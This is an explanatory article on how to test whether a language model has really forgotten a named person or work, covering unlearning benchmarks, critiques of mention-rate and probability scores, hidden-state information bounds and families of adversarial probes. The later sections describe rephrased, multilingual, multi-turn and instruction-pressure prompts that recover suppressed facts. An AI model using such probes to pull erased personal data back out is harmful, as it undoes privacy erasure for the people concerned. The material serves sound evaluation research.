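# Checking claims of entity unlearning with adversarial, name-free, hidden-state and repeated-unlearning tests

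## What it means to say a model has forgotten an entity

Entity unlearning changes a trained language model so that it no longer holds or uses knowledge about one named subject, such as a person, a book or a company. People want this because developers train these models on huge collections of text, much of it scraped from the web, that include private details and copyrighted works. Deleting the texts about the subject and retraining from scratch would be a clean solution, but it costs too much to repeat for every request. Researchers therefore look for ways to adjust the finished model with a little further training.

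One reason developers claim that a model has forgotten someone is legal. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased, and a developer has thirty days for each request, as Lee, Huang and colleagues note in *MUSE* (2024). But unlearning is weaker than deleting a row from a database. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) warn users not to treat reduced leakage as a guarantee that nobody can recover the information.

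Researchers describe the goal of unlearning using two datasets. The forget set contains the texts or question-answer pairs about the entity, and the retain set contains the data whose knowledge the model must keep. A perfectly unlearned model would behave like one trained the same way on the retain set alone. That model, called the never-taught reference, is the standard of comparison when training one is feasible.

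### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write the two steps like this, with $a_l$ for the vector after layer $l$:

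$$a'_l = a_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attention}(a_{l-1}), \qquad a_l = a'_l + \mathrm{MLP}(a'_l)$$

Each $a_l$ is a hidden state. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so information from a low layer can reach the last layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. This produces one score per token, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The simplest way to get an answer is to take the most likely token, append it to the prompt and run the model again.

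Given the prompt "The author of *Carrie* is Stephen", a model that has learned about the novelist puts most of the probability on "King". After unlearning, it might print another surname while still giving "King" a fifth of the probability, or it might give "King" a probability close to zero while a hidden state in a middle layer still encodes the fact. Someone who reads only the printed text would see the same thing in both cases.

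Many unlearning methods train a LoRA adapter (the name is short for low-rank adaptation) instead of the whole model. In the notation of Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, a weight matrix $W_0$ stays frozen and training changes only two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, whose product comes on top:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has about 65,000 trainable numbers in place of 16.8 million. The adapter leaves the original weights in place, so anyone who can detach it can restore the old model.

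### The unlearning methods

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse and pushes down the probability of the forget set. Nothing limits the push, and the model can collapse into nonsense. Gradient difference adds normal training on the retain set to contain the damage. NPO (negative preference optimisation) treats the forget set as a collection of rejected answers and minimises

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{f_\theta(x)}{f_{\text{target}}(x)}\right)\right]$$

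where $f_\theta(x)$ is the probability of a forget text under the model in training, $f_{\text{target}}(x)$ its probability under the original model, $\sigma$ a curve that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ a setting for how far the two may drift apart. Once the probability has dropped well below its starting value the loss is close to zero and the push fades. SimNPO is a simplified relative of NPO that bounds the objective too.

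Other methods work on the hidden states. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) steers the hidden states of forget prompts towards random directions. LUNAR (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) steers them towards the region where the model already declines to answer. It computes the average activation over prompts the model declines, subtracts the average over the forget set, and trains one MLP matrix so that the activations of forget prompts shift by that difference. ReGLU (Xiao and colleagues) starts a LoRA adapter along directions in which the forget set's hidden states vary a lot and the retain set's vary little. It also penalises overlap with the retain set's main directions.

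OPT-OUT uses optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. It targets real entities and explicitly trains the model to keep neighbouring and general knowledge. ERUF, from Mahmood and colleagues, finds the direction in the activations that distinguishes prompts about the subject from other prompts, damps it, and trains a LoRA adapter to reproduce the damped behaviour.

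### Invented authors and real people

Whether a never-taught reference exists depends mostly on the choice of entity. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 question-answer pairs each. They fine-tune a model on all 200, then apply an unlearning method to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. No earlier training text mentions these people, so the model can learn about them only from the pairs. Fine-tuning again without the authors to be removed therefore gives the never-taught reference, and this takes modest compute. The setting imitates a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article. The prompt to GPT-4 required the author's full name in every question, so TOFU's own questions are direct ones.

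In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) chose 200 famous people as unlearning targets, based on Wikipedia page views. They supply only each target's name and the original model, with no forget set or retain set to train on. The benchmark has 13,131 questions about the targets, 6,984 of them adversarial, and another 11,379 that test whether related knowledge survives. They kept only questions that Llama 3 8B had answered correctly, so at least that model had the knowledge before unlearning.

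RWKU cannot offer a reference model that was never trained on the target. The training data of most open models is not public, and even with access, a developer would have to find every text from which the model learned a fact about Stephen King, for example, and then pay for a full training run. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that teaching the facts first by fine-tuning, as TOFU does, would defeat the purpose of RWKU, which is to test knowledge from the original training. Yamashita and colleagues use made-up names such as "Jaime Vasquez" as a stand-in, comparing the model's activations for the target with its activations for these names. This is a reasonable approximation of ignorance, but it only captures how the original model responds to an unfamiliar name, and a model that had never been trained on Stephen King would differ in other ways too.

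MUSE falls between the two. It tests the unlearning of BBC news articles and of the Harry Potter books, and compares the results with a retrained model. For the books, the retain set consists of articles from a Harry Potter fan wiki, so the unlearned model is supposed to forget the novels but keep the fan knowledge. A good score on the books therefore shows that the model has forgotten the text, but not whether it has forgotten the entity.

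### Why the forget set misses so much

A single fact has a fairly definite wording that a method can train against, but an entity can be identified in many ways. Stephen King is also Richard Bachman, the writer of *Carrie*, the husband of Tabitha King and a novelist from Maine, and a model that no longer responds to his name may still respond to any of these. Mahmood and colleagues list aliases, descriptions, relations, associated facts and contextual clues as ways to reach knowledge of an entity after unlearning. The usual way to collect a forget set misses some of these. Yamashita and colleagues define theirs as the training texts that contain the target's name, and acknowledge that this leaves out texts that concern the target only implicitly.

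Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, measured the effect of these gaps. They distinguish the target set, which is everything the model holds about the entity, from the forget set that someone can assemble. For a TOFU author, the target set is the 20 original question-answer pairs. To imitate a developer who has only a name, they prompted the model to write and answer questions about the author, and kept a pair only if the model confirmed it in all five checks. They then matched each of these pairs to the original pair closest in meaning, and counted an original pair with no match as zero. 20 model-written pairs scored 0.31, where 1 is full coverage.

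Unlearning worked poorly when the forget set consisted of self-written pairs. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the relative probabilities the unlearned model and the never-taught reference give to right and wrong answers. A low value means that the test detects a difference between the two models. For NPO with added retain-set training on Llama 2 7B, forget quality rose from 0.03 before unlearning to 0.53 with the original pairs as the forget set, but only to 0.09 with the self-written ones.

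Increasing the set from 20 to 40 pairs raised coverage only to 0.41 and took about 36 rounds of prompting instead of six. With four of the five methods, general ability also fell as the set grew. When Ma and colleagues kept the size at 20 and swapped in original pairs, forget quality rose for most methods and general ability held steady. So what the set leaves out seems to matter more than its size. The model had learned only 20 pairs about each of these authors. For a real celebrity, nobody can list the target set, so coverage can't be computed.

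Testing on invented authors may also make the methods look more effective than they are. Ma and colleagues found that with three of the five methods, unlearning one fine-tuned author damaged knowledge of the other fine-tuned authors more than knowledge from the original training. That gap did not appear with real celebrities. This result measures side effects and is only indirect evidence about forgetting, but it suggests that facts learned in a short, late round of fine-tuning are easier to disturb, and that a method that succeeds on TOFU may remove less knowledge of a real person.

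### Suppression and removal

Incomplete coverage leaves some knowledge untouched. Unlearning can also fail on facts that the forget set does contain, by suppressing them instead of removing them. Yamashita and colleagues write that "muting a response is not the same as forgetting it." A model still encodes a suppressed fact but no longer expresses it, whereas it no longer encodes a removed one.

Ma and colleagues found that a model can stop giving the right answers about an entity and still often rank them above wrong ones. They trained Llama 2 7B to prefer replies like "I don't know" to questions about a TOFU author. The overlap between the model's answers and the true ones fell from 0.98 to 0.01, which on its own would suggest complete forgetting. But the model still gave the true answers an average probability of 0.35, down from 0.99 (after a correction for length). It also ranked the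 right answer first among six options 52% of the time, compared with 66% before and about 17% for guessing.

When these models lack information about an entity, they guess rather than refuse. In an example from Shen and colleagues, several models were asked for the date of an invented contract. The model retrained without the contract gave a wrong date with no sign of doubt, while LUNAR replied that it could not determine the date. The refusal is probably the better answer for a user, and Shen and colleagues count it as a merit, but it also distinguishes the unlearned model from one that never saw the contract. Maini and colleagues point out that if a model abstains every time someone asks about a person, testers cannot tell from its answers whether it still contains the information.

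### Four claims of rising strength

"The model has forgotten this person" can mean four different things, each requiring more evidence, and usually more access to the model, than the one before.

1. Asked about the entity by name, the model does not give the facts. A tester needs only the text of its answers.
2. Asked indirectly, through rephrasing, translation, an alias or a clue, the model still does not give them. Text is enough here too, but the tester needs far more prompts and can never try them all.
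3. The model does not encode the facts in a form that anyone can read off its hidden states. The tester needs the weights, or a service that exposes the hidden states.
4. After brief training on some of the forgotten facts, the model does not regain the others faster than a model that never knew them. The tester needs the weights, or at least permission to train the model, and also a never-taught reference.

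Token probabilities make tests with direct and indirect questions more sensitive, because they reveal an answer ranked just below the model's top choice. Mahmood and colleagues therefore pair the subject mention rate (SMR), which measures how often the name appears in the answers, with EL10, which measures the probability of words tied to the entity early in the answer.

The tests are ordered by how hard their evidence is to get, and a model that passes a harder test can still fail an easier one. For example, a model might relearn a fact slowly but still reveal it when asked in another language. If a tool fails to read a fact from the hidden states, the tool may just be too weak, so it helps to try it on an anchor, a model whose contents its builder knows.

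The claim about relearning is the hardest to support for real people. *RepSelect* (2026) comes fairly close. It unlearns ten RWKU celebrities together, lets an attacker retrain the model on a random half of the 801 passages used for unlearning, and scores the retrained model on fill-in-the-blank questions about the same people. This test can rank unlearning methods by how well they resist relearning, but without a reference model that was never taught about these celebrities, it cannot measure how fast a model would learn the same facts for the first time.

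## Why one score cannot settle whether an entity was unlearned

Papers on unlearning usually summarize forgetting with one or two scores calculated from the model's outputs. Mahmood and colleagues report several such scores for their method, ERUF, and for competing methods, and the scores often support different conclusions about the same model.

ERUF starts from 604 facts about 11 musicians, which Mahmood's team took from Wikipedia and Wikidata and turned into 5,824 prompts. It runs the prompts through the model, records activations inside the MLPs, and computes the average difference between the activations for a subject and those for a comparison set. It scales this difference to length one to get the subject's signature $d$. A small add-on module then replaces a hidden state $h$ with $h + \alpha\langle h, d\rangle d$. With $\alpha = -1$, this deletes only the part of $h$ along $d$. The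 module acts only when that part is unusually large. Each time it acts, ERUF pairs the resulting refusal with the original model's factual answer, and it trains a LoRA adapter to prefer the refusal. Further penalties lower the probability of the factual answer and of the subject's name, and limit changes to the model's behavior on unrelated prompts. After training, ERUF removes the module and keeps the adapter.

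None of these penalties uses hidden states. The adapter learns to refuse as the damped model did, but the training objective does not require the signature itself to get weaker.

### Three scores and three labels

SMR counts the answers that name the subject, as a percentage of all prompts. EL10 adds up the probability that the model places on tokens tied to the subject over the first ten generated tokens, and divides it by the same quantity before unlearning:

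$$\text{EL10} = \frac{m_{\text{after}}}{m_{\text{before}}}$$

A value of 1 means no change. Utility drift is the percentage change in perplexity on unrelated text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a rise means damage.

Mahmood and colleagues combine SMR and EL10 into three labels, which they describe as a heuristic:

- Type I, "true erasure": SMR at most 5% and EL10 below 1.
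- Type II, "obfuscation": SMR at most 5% and EL10 above 1.
- Type III, "instability": SMR above 5%, whatever the EL10.

SMR and EL10 can rank methods in opposite orders. ReGLU has an SMR of 1.52%, which looks like near-complete forgetting, but an EL10 of 13.13. SimNPO has an EL10 of 0.82, which would pass on its own, but it names the subject in 72.73% of its answers (its SMR). ERUF keeps both Qwen 8B and Qwen 14B under the 5% SMR limit, but their EL10 values are 11.03 and 0.038. The two models would look equally successful if judged by SMR alone.

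Utility drift also hides differences. In an earlier version of the paper, which called the method KIF, drift stayed within 1.5% for all nine models. The same version reports that after unlearning, accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and by 3.9 points on SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations.

It helps to have both SMR and EL10, but neither score can prove as much as the labels imply. A low SMR is not proof that the model stays silent, and a low EL10 is not proof that the knowledge is gone.

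### What a low mention rate leaves open

SMR counts names, which are a poor marker of knowledge. ERUF's direct prompts contain the subject's name, so a model can produce it just by repeating the question. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) give examples in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* from two models they trained to forget people who have Wikipedia articles. Asked where Benedetto Varchi was born, one model replied that it couldn't find any information on Benedetto Varchi. The other replied, wrongly, that Benedetto Varchi was born in New York City. Neither reply reveals a fact, but SMR would count both as leaks because they contain the name, and it would not count a reply that gave only the right city.

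There is also the question of how many prompts lie behind a rate. The SMR values for ERUF include 0.00%, 3.33%, 6.67% and 13.33%, which are exactly what 0, 1, 2 and 4 leaks in 30 prompts would give. If a model leaks at a true rate $p$ and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible:

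$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 30 prompts this is 9.5%, almost twice the cut-off for Type I. The same reasoning, extended to runs with one leak, gives these limits:

| Leaks observed | Observed rate | Highest plausible true rate (95%, one-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 0% | 39% |
| 0 of 30 | 0% | 9.5% |
| 1 of 30 | 3.3% | 14.9% |
| 0 of 59 | 0% | just under 5% |
| 1 of 66 | 1.5% | 7.0% |

A tester would need at least 59 prompts with no leaks to rule out a true rate of 5%. ReGLU's 1.52% is consistent with one leak in 66 prompts, so its true rate could still be above the cut-off. Another table in the ERUF paper lists ReGLU's SMR as 10.6%, which is consistent with seven leaks in 66 prompts and would move it from Type II to Type III. The row for six prompts matters because an erasure request concerns one person. In a separate ERUF experiment on ten people, the individual rates are multiples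 of one sixth, so a score of zero for any one person is weak evidence of unlearning.

With 30 prompts, a model with one leak stays under the limit and a model with two exceeds it, so a single answer can change the label. If leaks were independent, a model that names the subject on one prompt in ten would still stay under the limit about 18% of the time. But the prompts come from a small number of templates about the same few people, so leaks probably come in clusters, and 30 prompts then carry less information than 30 unrelated ones.

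### What EL10 measures

EL10 is meant to detect what SMR misses, and it does detect a name that ranks just below the model's top choice. It is calculated from the model's output probabilities, not from its hidden states. Mahmood and colleagues describe it as a measure of latent traces and write that a low EL10 means attenuated internal representations, but this is an inference about something the score does not measure.

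EL10 also overlaps with one of ERUF's training penalties:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{name}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\log\Big(1-\sum_{v\in V_{\text{name}}} p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a refusal of $T$ tokens, and $V_{\text{name}}$ is a set of at most 12 tokens from the subject's name. ERUF's penalty grows as the model puts more probability on the name while refusing, so training lowers nearly the same quantity that EL10 measures. SimNPO and ReGLU have no such term, so a comparison on EL10 favours ERUF.

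The earlier version of the paper gives some idea of how much this matters. When the team removed the name penalty for Llama 8B, EL10 rose from 0.066 to 0.275 and SMR from 0.00% to 3.33%. EL10 was still well below 1, so the penalty explains part of the fall and the rest of the training explains the remainder. The table's labels are puzzling, though. Both new values meet the conditions for Type I, but the table marks the run as Type III. It also marks another run, with an SMR of 0.00% and an EL10 of 0.098, as Type II, so it is safer to rely on the numbers and check the labels against them.

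A bigger problem is that EL10 is a ratio, and a ratio of very small numbers can be large without meaning much. In an appendix, Mahmood and colleagues vary how readily the add-on module acts. One setting gives an EL10 of 10.40, which looks like a tenfold return of the subject, but the underlying probability mass is only 0.000129. Dividing that mass by 10.40 gives about 0.0000124 before unlearning, so the name's probability rose from roughly 12 in a million to 129 in a million. A user would be very unlikely to see the name either before or after.

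The ratio also varies from run to run. Under the most aggressive setting, two runs that differed only in their random seed gave EL10 values of 14.92 and 4.27. Both count as Type II, but under another setting, changing the seed changed the label.

The starting mass varies enormously between people. In the experiment on ten people, the EL10 column holds the mass itself instead of a ratio. Before unlearning, the model named Taylor Swift and Gordon Ramsay each in 83% of its answers, but the mass was 0.00000089 for Swift and 0.0496 for Ramsay, about 56,000 times as much. The model must usually reach Swift's name after the tenth token, or write it in a form that the token list misses. In either case, her starting mass is a poor measure of what the model knows about her.

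Because EL10 is a ratio of two masses, it can make a weak result look better than a strong one. If the mass for Ramsay fell by just a tenth, his EL10 would be 0.9, on the "erasure" side of the line, but his remaining mass would still be about 350 times that of the run that scored 10.40. Reports of EL10 should therefore include both masses alongside the ratio.

The cut-off at 1 has no clear justification either. It is based on comparing the unlearned model with the original rather than with a model that was never taught about the entity. Such a model would also assign some probability to a name that appears in the question, and nobody knows whether its EL10 would be 0.1 or 3.

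These problems make the contrast between the two Qwen models hard to interpret. The earlier version of the paper attributes it to size, on the grounds that reasoning models such as Qwen spread a fact over entangled chains of reasoning that only the larger ones can disentangle, while standard models such as Llama and Mistral allow clean erasure at any size. But the table that reports both Qwen scores puts Llama 3B, a standard model, at 3.06. The Qwen scores, 11.03 and 0.038, differ by much more than the scores from the two seeds above, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, though each comes from a single run. Without its masses, an EL10 of 11.03 could describe anything from a trace in the ten-thousandths to a name that the model is close to printing.

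### What a forget quality of 0.99 means

TOFU's forget quality avoids one of these weaknesses, because it compares the unlearned model with a never-taught reference. Maini and colleagues begin with a truth ratio for each question $q$ about a forgotten author:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The $\hat a_i$ are five wrong answers that keep the template of the right one, $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the right answer, and the exponents correct for length. The right answer is paraphrased because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the right one gets 0.4, the ratio is 0.25, and the model clearly favours the right answer. The ratio should usually be closer to 1 for a model that has to guess. It can therefore expose a model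 that refuses every question but still gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

The next step compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with the reference's. For each model, let $F(r)$ be the share of questions with a truth ratio of at most $r$. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two curves:

$$D = \max_r \left| F_{\text{unlearned}}(r) - F_{\text{reference}}(r) \right|$$

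The forget quality is the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

Mahmood and colleagues report a p-value of 0.99 for ERUF on Llama 2 7B after unlearning 20 of TOFU's invented authors. They compare it with 0.45 for SimNPO and 0.29 for NPO, both taken from the SimNPO paper. Because those 20 authors come with 400 questions, one can calculate from each p-value the largest gap between the curves being compared. The gap is about 3 percentage points for ERUF, 6 for SimNPO and 7 for NPO, and the test would reject at the usual 5% level only if the gap reached almost 10 points. ERUF does come closest to the reference, but its lead over SimNPO looks much larger in p-values, 0.99 against 0.45, than in gaps, 3 points against 6.

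The score is good evidence that ERUF did more than teach the model to decline, which is one simple kind of suppression. In the same comparison, a model trained to reply "I don't know" gets a forget quality of about $3 \times 10^{-14}$.

A p-value of 0.99 means that the test found no difference, not that the model forgot 99% of the material, and the test can miss a small difference. When two independent samples come from the same distribution, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so even a perfect method would be no more likely to score 0.99 than any other value. In TOFU, however, both models answer the same questions, so their ratios rise and fall together, which pushes p-values upwards.

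The test also ignores which question produced which ratio. Suppose the reference favours the right answer on 40 questions by luck, and the unlearned model favours it on 40 others because it retains the information. The two curves could still match perfectly. Comparing the ratios question by question would help, but TOFU's published score doesn't do that.

A low forget quality is just as ambiguous. Gradient ascent scores about $2 \times 10^{-16}$, and its model utility, TOFU's combined score for what the model should keep, is 0.00. The test is right that this model differs from the reference, but the model has collapsed, and a model that remembers everything would also score low.

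ERUF's 0.99 comes from a single run on questions that give each author's full name, and the model was taught about these authors only in a short round of fine-tuning. The score doesn't carry over to the musicians in the rest of the paper, because there is no reference model that was never taught about them.

### Uncertainty as a standard

Sun and colleagues take a different approach and define forgetting through uncertainty. They treat a fact as a link between a subject and an object, such as "Wilhelm Wattenbach, born in, Rantzau". A model has unlearned the fact if it is about as uncertain of the object as a model whose training data $\mathcal{D}$ lacked the fact $F$:

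$$H_\theta(Y \mid X, R; \mathcal{D}) \approx H_\theta(Y \mid X, R; \mathcal{D}\setminus F)$$

$X$ is the subject, $R$ the relation, $Y$ the possible objects, and $H$ the entropy, which is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when every option is equally likely. Obfuscation here means adding false links without cutting the true one. Probability moves from the true answer to a few distractors, so the entropy is lower than it would be for a model with no knowledge of the answer. For example, a model that assigns 60% probability to Berlin and 40% to Rantzau has an entropy of 0.67, while one that assigns equal probability to 100 towns has an entropy of 4.6.

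This differs from what the ERUF labels measure, although Mahmood and colleagues say the work of Sun's team inspired them. The definition uses neither SMR nor EL10, and neither metric measures how the model distributes probability over possible answers. A model with many false facts about Wattenbach could fall into any of the three types, depending on how often it repeats his name.

Scores on open-ended questions cannot distinguish removed knowledge from obfuscated knowledge, because an invented birthplace and an admission of ignorance both differ from the true answer. Sun and colleagues therefore add two kinds of question. A yes-or-no question asks about one candidate answer ("Was Wilhelm Wattenbach born in Rantzau?"). A multiple-choice question offers the true answer, one false answer used in the obfuscation training, and other false answers that the training never mentioned. They argue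 that a model that answers "Berlin" to the open question may still pick Rantzau from a list, because the original link between Wattenbach and Rantzau survives. The multiple-choice probe has 238 questions about the forgotten people, but the yes-or-no probe has only 23 questions that contain the true answer, so each one changes the accuracy on that set by more than four percentage points.

Entropy doesn't depend on which answer gets the probability. If an ignorant model gives 60% to Berlin because many German scholars were born there, and an unlearned model gives 60% to the true answer, Rantzau, because it remembers, their entropies can be identical. Matching the ignorant model's uncertainty is necessary for forgetting but not sufficient, so a tester should also check the probability of the true answer.

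Their other criterion, that a model without the knowledge should refuse, depends on the model. They argue that a modern instruction-tuned model that doesn't hallucinate will say it has no information. But the retrained model in the LUNAR experiments invented a date for a contract it had never seen, so refusing would differ from how that model behaves when it lacks the knowledge.

Sun and colleagues also propose an unlearning method, DF-MCQ, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over multiple-choice options about the target. The trained model refuses 92.72% of the open-ended questions about forgotten people. This result is more informative than the model's near-random uncertainty on multiple-choice probes, because the training loss contains only multiple-choice questions. However, Sun and colleagues did tune the learning rate until the model refused to write about the target.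 The method optimises directly for uncertainty on multiple-choice questions, so training and testing overlap there, as they do with EL10.

### Information that never reaches the output

All of these scores use only what comes out of the model, and that sets a limit that more prompts or a better formula cannot remove. A stricter definition of removal makes the limit clear. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ask what would happen if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it had dated from 1949, and the training texts had said so. If unlearning removes the date, the weights afterwards should not depend on which year was correct, apart from the usual randomness of training. With $\theta$ for the weights before unlearning, $U$ for the unlearning procedure and $Y$ for the answer, the condition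 is

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Nobody can check this condition directly on a finished model, because its developers trained it on only one version of the fact. But it is useful for working out what an output score could miss.

Imagine two copies of a model. One learned from real texts, which credit *Carrie* to Stephen King, and the other from altered texts, which credit it to Stephen Crane. A developer applies the same unlearning method to both and gives both the prompt "The author of *Carrie* is Stephen". To keep the arithmetic small, let the last hidden state have two numbers and the vocabulary three tokens: "King", "Fry" and "Crane". The matrix that turns the hidden state into logits is

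$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

with one row per token. Suppose that the last hidden state is $(1, 3)$ in the copy that learned "King" and $(1, 0)$ in the copy that learned "Crane".

| Token | Logit, "King" copy | Logit, "Crane" copy | Probability in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | 1 + 6 = 7 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 24% |
| Fry | 2 + 6 = 8 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 67% |
| Crane | 0 + 6 = 6 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 9% |

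The second number in the hidden state adds the same amount to every logit. Softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials, so adding 6 to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by $e^6$, which cancels. Both copies therefore answer "Fry" 67% of the time, and you could not distinguish them by sampling from this prompt, however many times you repeated it. But you can tell from the second number which author the training texts named. If the two authors were equally likely beforehand, the hidden state carries one bit of information about the fact and the output carries none.

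Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove a general version. Take a direction $v$ of length one in the space of hidden states. They call it $\varepsilon$-insensitive if a step of length one along $v$ changes every logit by the same amount, give or take $\varepsilon$. Let $S$ be the sensitive fact, $R$ the last hidden state, $C$ the prompt plus the tokens so far, and $Z$ the next token. The position of $R$ along $v$, measured from its average, is $\mu_S + \zeta$, where $\mu_S$ is the average position for a given fact and $\zeta$ is normally distributed noise with variance $\tau^2$. If $\zeta$ and the part of $R$ at right angles to $v$ are independent of the fact and the context, then

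$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

$N(\mu_S)$ is the entropy power, a measure of how widely $\mu_S$ spreads. The left-hand bound sets the minimum information about the fact in the hidden state. This minimum grows as the fact moves the hidden state further relative to the noise. The right-hand bound sets the maximum information about the fact in the output. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the output contains no information about the fact, however much the hidden state contains.

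The proof of the cap follows the same steps as the example. Replacing one fact with another moves the hidden state along $v$, which shifts the logits. Softmax cancels the part of the shift that all logits share. The rest is at most $\varepsilon$ times the distance moved, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two output distributions is at most half the square of this bound. Averaging over pairs of facts gives the variance.

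The cancellation doesn't need to be exact. If the 2 in the "King" row of the example becomes 2.01, $\varepsilon$ is 0.005, and the probability of "King" differs between the copies by about half a percentage point. The output then carries at most 0.00006 natural-log units of information, compared with 0.69 in the hidden state.

The theorem's left-hand bound guarantees nothing for a fact with two possible answers, because the entropy power of a quantity that takes only a few separate values is zero. The example still shows the same separation by direct calculation. The theorem also assumes noise that is independent of the prompt. This is an idealisation, because in a model with fixed weights the prompt completely determines the hidden state. The result makes most sense as a statement about different possible trainings, like the two copies above.

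It also proves only that such a separation is possible. Experiments are needed to determine whether a real model's output matrix has such a direction and whether unlearning moves facts into it. Reisizadeh and colleagues offer some evidence that real methods leave this kind of gap. Decoders they trained on the hidden states of unlearned models recovered content that no longer appeared in the outputs.

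ERUF could therefore score well on SMR, EL10 and forget quality even if its adapter leaves the fact in place. The three scores would be the same for both copies in the example, because each depends only on output probabilities. But the cancellation holds for a particular prompt at a particular step. A differently worded question produces different hidden states, and the later layers may then carry the fact into a direction that affects the logits. So output tests can still find suppressed knowledge if they include enough different wordings.

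## Tests that rephrase the question and press for an answer

An adversarial probe is a question meant to recover a forgotten fact in a way the unlearning may not have covered, such as with new wording, in another language or by demanding a straight answer. The questions themselves are harmless, and a typical one asks for the public role of a singer the model should have forgotten. Nobody can write out every possible question, so testers group probes into families, each of which checks for one way the unlearning may be too narrow.

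Mahmood and colleagues report results for nine families of probe. Besides four that point to the subject without the full name, they use:

- Direct profile: asks for basic public facts about the subject. A model that still answers these needs no cleverer test.
- Instruction pressure: insists on a specific, factual answer. This checks whether the model stays silent when the prompt pushes it to comply.
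- Multi-turn: introduces the clue gradually, in the style of a short conversation.
- Multilingual: gives an indirect clue and asks for the answer in another language.
- Mixed query: combines a clue about the forgotten subject with a question about someone the model should still know.

### When a response counts as recovery

Mahmood and colleagues ran these probes on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same 11 musicians as before and close to 1,500 prompts. The model answered each prompt once and always chose the most likely next token. A response $x$ counts as recovery if

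$$A(x) = 1 \quad \text{or} \quad K(x) \ge 0.15 \quad \text{or} \quad M(x) \ge 0.02$$

$A$ is 1 if the response contains the subject's name or a known alias. $K$ is the share of the subject's keywords that appear in the response. $M$ is the probability that the model assigns, over eight generated tokens, to up to 12 tokens tied to the subject. Mahmood and colleagues deliberately made the rule permissive.

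| Model | Responses with an alias | Average share of keywords | Average target probability | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.95% | 16.53% | 0.044 | 63.89% |
| SimNPO | 36.23% | 21.46% | 0.040 | 74.63% |
| ReGLU | 9.57% | 18.28% | 0.036 | 72.12% |
| ERUF | 9.54% | 4.63% | 0.014 | 20.15% |

ERUF cuts recovery by more than two thirds, while SimNPO and ReGLU raise it above the original model's level. ReGLU and ERUF name the subject almost equally often, so nearly all of the difference in recovery between them comes from the rule's keyword and probability criteria. Subtracting the alias column from the recovery column gives the share of responses that count as recovery without naming the subject, which is 62.6% for ReGLU and 10.6% for ERUF.

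It is unclear how much those responses reveal. If a subject has six keywords or fewer, one is enough to reach 15%. If that keyword is "singer", a model that repeats the clue in the question would count as having recovered the subject. The probability criterion also favours ERUF, for the same reason EL10 does.

The results by family show where ERUF is weakest:

| Probe family | Recovery: original | SimNPO | ReGLU | ERUF | Alias hits: original | Alias hits: ERUF |
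|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct profile | 77.14% | 84.85% | 54.55% | 12.86% | 61.43% | 1.43% |
| Instruction pressure | 69.73% | 70.91% | 59.39% | 34.05% | 42.16% | 24.86% |
| Multi-turn | 41.85% | 51.52% | 55.76% | 23.50% | 23.37% | 14.21% |
| Multilingual | 84.46% | 93.75% | 85.23% | 32.81% | 38.34% | 11.98% |
| Mixed query | 39.75% | 65.00% | 68.18% | 5.04% | 15.48% | 0.00% |

ERUF's most worrying results are in the alias columns. On direct-profile questions, which resemble its training prompts, it names the subject about 2% as often as the original model does. Under instruction pressure and in multi-turn prompts, it does so about 60% as often. This difference suggests that ERUF probably suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it. Some of these responses may only repeat an alias from the prompt, but that alone would not explain why pressure has such a large effect. ReGLU does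 better than ERUF on names, giving the subject's name in only 4.85% of its responses under instruction pressure, but it does 25 points worse on the combined rule.

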